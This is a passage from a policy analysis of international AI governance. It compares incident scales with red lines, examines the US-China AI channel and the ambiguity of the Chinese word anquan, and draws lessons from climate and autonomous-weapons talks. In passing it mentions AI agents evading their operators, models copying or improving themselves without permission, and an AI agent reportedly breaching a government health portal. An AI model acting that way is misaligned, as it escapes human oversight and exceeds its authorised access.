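Nuclear safety has a scale of this kind, developed by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency. Governments have used it since 1990 to rate nuclear events from 0 to 7. It gives officials and the public a common vocabulary, but the country where an accident happens usually does the rating. Japanese authorities first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then raised it to 7 a month later. Early information was poor, so the low rating doesn't prove bad faith. But a government embarrassed by its own company's AI would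 have an incentive to report a grade 3 incident as a grade 2, and the other side might not find out.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines takes the opposite approach. Its supporters launched it at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, including Yoshua Bengio. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for, and to enforce these limits robustly. The organisers' examples include giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons, and systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human permission.

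The case for red lines rests on harms that nobody can undo. Under a graded response, governments react when something goes wrong and react more strongly if it gets worse, which doesn't help if the first serious failure leaves no chance for correction. The signatories also believe that meaningful control will become harder as AI improves, so a scheme that grows slowly could arrive too late. A prohibition is also harder for a company to bargain over than a place on a scale, because with a scale someone can always propose one more warning before anyone has to stop.

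However, a red line is only as clear as its definition. More than two years after Seoul, governments have not produced a single threshold for severe risk, and in late November, a month before the Call's own deadline, no agreement was in place. A fixed line can also reward a developer for stopping just short of it, or for not running the test that would show the developer had crossed it.

The two approaches could be combined, though their supporters disagree. A red line could be the top grade of a scale, with an order to stop as the response. Liu's scheme, at least in outline, has no grade at which a government gives up the right to decide for itself, and the Call includes no government response to the many incidents that fall short of the line.

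The talks in Shenzhen offer some support to each side. The only specific commitment Bessent reported, on humans in military decisions, has the form of a red line, and Trump and Xi apparently agreed on it faster than their officials could define an incident. But nobody seems to have announced how either country would check that the other was keeping it, and Bessent's three versions of the commitment show that a short prohibition can leave a lot open to interpretation.

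### One word for safety and security

Shared terms would have to deal with the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security" in English. AI safety usually means preventing accidents and unintended behaviour, such as an agent evading its operators, while AI security usually means protecting against people who intend harm, such as thieves who steal a model's weights. The English terms overlap, but the choice between them can change which ministry does the work. Britain and the United States have both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

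Chinese speakers can distinguish safety from security by adding words, but official phrases often leave them out. In English versions of his speeches, Xi asks for "security and controllability" in July 2026 and warns of "safety risks" in November. Two translators probably chose different English words for the same Chinese one, though an American reader might conclude that Xi's concern had changed from hackers to accidents.

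The Chinese word is also broader politically, since official Chinese thinking treats political stability as part of national *anquan*. China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. If an American company's chatbot told thousands of Chinese users how to organise a protest, a Chinese official could call that an *anquan* incident and ask why the US government had not warned China. An American official would see a product working normally and might regard the complaint as a demand for censorship.

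So far the ambiguity has done little harm, and it may have made the dialogue easier to announce. In both governments' English versions, the sentences that set up the dialogue and the channel refer to "risks", "benefits" and "incidents" and do not use "safety" or "security". The ambiguity will cause difficulty when officials have to say which incidents count. They could avoid most of that difficulty by describing events instead of qualities. For example, "an AI agent entered a computer system without the owner's permission" means much the same in both languages, whichever noun the heading uses.

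### Opposed at the United Nations, agreed in Washington

At the UN Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September, the day Xi's state visit began, the United States repeated its objection to global governance of AI. China wants the United Nations at the centre of that governance, and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Two days after the Council met, the White House announced the bilateral channel.

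These positions conflict less than they appear to. A channel between two governments has no secretariat, no vote and no outside judge, so the United States could accept it without accepting global governance. China could treat it as recognition that the two countries are equals, and still promote the UN everywhere else. The channel also doesn't require the two governments to restrict any company or to agree on human rights, open models or who should have access to chips.

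Cooperation this narrow has a good precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed on very little, promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement could work without a numerical threshold because each government gained from the other's warnings and because a nuclear detonation is hard to mistake for anything else. An AI agent moving through a network is much easier to miss, or to mistake for an ordinary criminal.

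Two governments can also enforce such a promise informally, since either can stop sending warnings if the other stops. This kind of enforcement is much harder among the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, because most of them would have few warnings to send.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is less hopeful. According to VOA, he thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to hide both its failures and its progress. He still thinks talking can build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also had a modest short-term aim, which was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the dangers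 and what it can do about them at home. By that standard, the channel could be useful before anyone defines an incident, though it would offer little protection in a real emergency.

Other countries would gain if the channel prevented a crisis between the two largest AI powers. But they would have no part in defining an incident, and they might not hear about incidents that affect them. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. A trigger limited to websites in the United States and China would not have required anyone to report that breach. A bilateral definition could also spread, as the Bletchley wording on frontier AI did. If Washington and Beijing treated incidents as serious only above, say, $1 billion in damage, a loss that would cripple a small economy might not count.

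The rules for nuclear accidents are a possible model for including other countries. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring a country to notify the IAEA, and any country that might be affected, of a nuclear accident whose fallout could be significant beyond its borders. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. The United States and China could similarly keep the details of an AI incident between themselves and send a short warning to any country whose systems were at risk. They would need either a body to pass on the warnings or a list of contacts in other capitals, and the United States would probably accept the list more readily.

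## Two older negotiations that began with an undefined danger: climate and autonomous weapons

Governments were negotiating over undefined dangers long before they turned to AI. In 1992 they promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without settling what level of warming that meant, and it took them 17 years to agree on a number. In 2014 they began to discuss limits on autonomous weapons without an agreed definition of such weapons, which negotiators reached 12 years later. These cases help test whether vague wording eventually becomes precise or only postpones the dispute.

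### How "dangerous" became 2°C, then 1.5°C

Article 2 of the 1992 UN climate convention commits governments to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". It doesn't specify that level, but it sets three criteria: ecosystems must have time to adapt naturally, food production must not be threatened, and economic development must be able to continue sustainably. These criteria can imply different limits, since warming that kills a coral reef may not harm a wheat harvest in Canada.

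The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, left them to choose the level. Its 2001 assessment described the choice as a value judgement that science could inform but not settle. One chart in the assessment showed how five kinds of harm, from the loss of reefs and glaciers to the collapse of an ice sheet, become more likely or more serious as the world warms. Ministers could use it to see roughly what each limit would mean. The AI expert bodies have yet to offer a comparable scale for model capabilities.

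The European Union's environment ministers adopted a limit of 2°C in 1996, but the other large economies accepted the figure only in 2009. At the Copenhagen conference that December, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of an accord that recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela were among the countries that objected, so the conference took note of the accord instead of adopting it. A year later, in Cancún, governments adopted the 2°C limit in a formal decision.

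Small island states had wanted a limit of 1.5°C, because higher seas could make some of them uninhabitable. In Cancún they won a review of whether the 2°C limit was strict enough. Negotiators questioned scientists between 2013 and 2015, and the final report concluded that 2°C was better seen as a line to defend than as a level up to which warming was safe. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, then assembled a coalition of rich and poor countries at the Paris conference in December 2015. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

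The vague wording of the 1992 climate treaty helped the island states. Everyone had already accepted the treaty's objective, so they had to argue only about its level, and they could do so at a meeting every year.

The Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit is also imprecise, because the agreement doesn't define "pre-industrial", the baseline for the warming, or specify how many years to average. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, but scientists usually count the limit as crossed only when an average over about 20 years exceeds it. Two governments could therefore disagree for several years about whether the world had crossed 1.5°C, though this is a much smaller disagreement than one about what "dangerous" means.

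### Agreeing on a number and acting on it

Governments accepted their first binding limits on emissions before they had agreed on a dangerous level of warming. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The United States never ratified it, and it set no limits for China or India. The Paris Agreement set a common temperature limit but let each country choose its own national target. Countries must submit a new target every five years, but the agreement doesn't directly oblige them to meet it. Governments probably found it easier to accept a precise temperature limit because it didn't determine what any particular country had to do.

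Scientists can calculate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit within a temperature limit, but each country's share depends on what governments think is fair. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that, from the start of 2020, people could emit about 500 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. That was between 12 and 13 years of emissions at the rate of the time. The United States would get about 20 billion tonnes if countries divided the total by population, and about 65 billion if they divided it by current emissions.

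Emissions policy has followed slowly. Annual greenhouse gas emissions were 54% higher in 2019 than in 1990, according to the IPCC. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* put them at a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024 and projected warming of 2.8°C this century under current policies. Forecasts at the time of the Paris Agreement were 3 to 3.5°C, so there has been some progress. But solar and wind power have also become much cheaper since then, which would have reduced emissions anyway.

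The 1.5°C figure has had its clearest effect on national laws. In Paris, governments asked the IPCC to report on 1.5°C of warming. Its 2018 report found that limiting warming to that level would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Britain, which already had a legal target of an 80% cut by 2050, then asked its advisers to reconsider and raised the target to 100% in 2019. But governments can still change their minds, and the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

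### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty on these weapons, accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of using the consensus rule to block negotiations on one (*UN*, 2025).

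In 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked it to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty or a set of guidelines, so work could begin before the parties agreed on which it would be.

The General Assembly, which decides by vote, moved faster. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. The resolution mandated a meeting but did not ban anything.

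### Defining the weapon

Roughly, an autonomous weapon picks and attacks its own targets. The Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) described weapons and other components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system that only recommends targets to a soldier would not fit this description. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Liu named the definition as one of the main disagreements and thought the experts might not reach consensus at all.

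At their last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the delegates were still arguing about individual words in the definition. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, South Korea suggested that the definition mention "lethal force". Panama replied that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property. A narrow reading of the Korean wording would have excluded a drone that attacks only radar stations or bridges.

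Delegates also disagreed about weapons whose targets a person has already chosen. The chair wanted to exempt an attack on a "specific group of targets". Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", because it feared that the chair's phrase would let a machine choose individual victims from a broad category. Suppose an operator sees four tanks by a bridge and sends a drone to destroy them. Both versions would exempt that drone, but Bangladesh wanted to be sure that a drone ordered to destroy any tank within 20 kilometres counted as autonomous. Ireland, supporting a proposal from Brazil, raised the further problem that an operator's judgement goes out of date. In this example, the four tanks could be next to a school an hour later.

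The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, kept his own phrase but read an explanation into the record. According to a United Nations transcript, he said the exemption applies only to a group that the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. He added that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. A drone sold as remotely piloted would therefore count if it could also find and attack targets on its own. These explanations resolve much of the ambiguity, but a government that dislikes them may later argue that they are not part of the text.

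The experts adopted their report by consensus, despite Liu's doubt that this would happen. Its official date is 4 September, but the chair had stopped the clock, and the meeting ended early the next morning. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the definition covers one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention.

### What the consensus cost

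Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down". The report affirms that international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version does not mention the design and development of autonomous weapons, ethics, or whether a system is predictable and explainable.

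Another United Nations transcript shows that the chair removed a paragraph dealing with manufacturing, among other things, over the choice between "shall" and "should". Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria regretted the removal. Belgium had warned in March against deleting text in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

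Governments also endorsed the report for opposite reasons, agreeing on what the weapon is but not on whether to regulate it. Türkiye joined on the understanding that the report created no new obligations, and said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. A week later, Austria told a preparatory meeting that the report should now serve as the basis for negotiating one. Russia welcomed the report too, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to keep weapons under human control. These statements appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

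By then 76 states wanted to begin treaty negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, or 55% of its members. Before the November review conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them. The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker mandate. Experts will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they may recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

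Activists blamed Russia and the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Diplomats quoted by the Guardian, and cited in the Romanian Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, said that Russia had obstructed the talks from the first day. They said the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept, but that they had not committed to a treaty. China was open to a new protocol.

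The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts now have to produce an instrument, not just elements of one. Negotiators have defined the weapon more precisely, but they have left the legal force of any rules as vague as it was in 2023.

### Which conditions the AI summits share

| Condition | Climate | Autonomous weapons | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Global average temperature | None; governments agreed on a description | Training computation, a poor guide to danger |
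| A body that must return to the question | A conference every year, with a secretariat | Regular meetings, and a review conference about every five years | No; each host sets the agenda |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus | None; governments endorse the host's text or stay out |
| Leading powers gain from delay | Yes, especially exporters of oil and gas | Yes, if they are developing the weapons | Partly; they compete but also fear misuse |

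A degree of warming means the same in 2026 as it did in 2015, and any government can check how much warming has occurred against public records. AI has no equivalent measure, since neither training computation nor test scores track danger as consistently. A test that was hard for one generation of models may be easy for the next.

The weapons talks suggest that governments can manage without a numerical threshold when the question is close to yes or no. A model either has or hasn't copied itself to an outside computer without permission, so a careful description might be enough for that danger. A model's help with a biological weapon is a matter of degree, so that danger would still need a threshold.

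The lack of a standing body is easier to fix. A climate host can neglect an issue, as France neglected the Seoul thresholds when it hosted the AI summit, but the climate secretariat keeps the issue on the agenda. The review that the islands won in Cancún went ahead under three later hosts. AI has scientific bodies that report regularly, but no political meeting has to respond to their reports. The UN Dialogue comes closest, and its last authorised session is in May 2027. Regular meetings don't guarantee a shared definition, however, since the weapons experts held them for years before agreeing on one.

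AI negotiations also have no equivalent of the small island states. Tuvalu knew it would be among the first to suffer from a loose limit, and it had little to gain from the emissions others wanted to protect. No group of countries knows that an engineered pathogen or an uncontrolled model would harm it first, and most developing states want more of the technology. Scientists and campaigners, who have no vote, are therefore the main source of pressure for a strict threshold.

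Consensus does not always require every country to agree. In Cancún, Bolivia alone opposed the final decision, and the Mexican foreign minister, who was presiding, declared it adopted anyway on the grounds that consensus did not give one country a veto. Overruling Russia or the United States would be much harder. The consensus rule has also produced a strict ban. In 1995 the parties to the weapons convention prohibited lasers designed to blind people, which the major military powers were willing to give up. The interests of those powers may therefore explain more about the deadlock than the rule does.

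AI summits have no such obstacle, because a host can publish a text without every government's support, as France did in Paris. A group of willing governments could publish a threshold now. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions took a similar route in 2008, when they adopted a treaty outside the weapons convention. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. If the United States and China also stayed out of an agreement on a frontier AI threshold, it would lack the governments with the most direct authority over most of the leading developers, though it could still affect companies that want to sell in the countries that adopted it.

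The incentive to delay limits on AI falls somewhere between those for autonomous weapons and climate. The United States and China each hope to stay ahead or catch up, so both have a reason to delay, as they do with weapons. But a criminal with a capable model could harm either country, so they share some of the damage, as they do with climate change. Restraining AI is also a smaller task than cutting emissions in one respect, because at most a few dozen companies can train a frontier model, while cutting emissions means changing how billions of people travel, heat their homes and eat.

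Both analogies are weakest on time. Seventeen years after Bletchley Park would be 2040, and even the two years that the weapons experts now have is a long time in AI. In den Bosch hoped that a definition of autonomous weapons based on capability would "withstand the test of time". A threshold for AI could use the same approach, since a description of what a model can do ages more slowly than a list of models or a test score. But the description may still come too late to stop that ability from spreading. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists two meetings of the weapons experts this year, six months apart. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to seven months, so an AI group that met as often could describe a dangerous ability at one session and find it in a freely downloadable model by the next.
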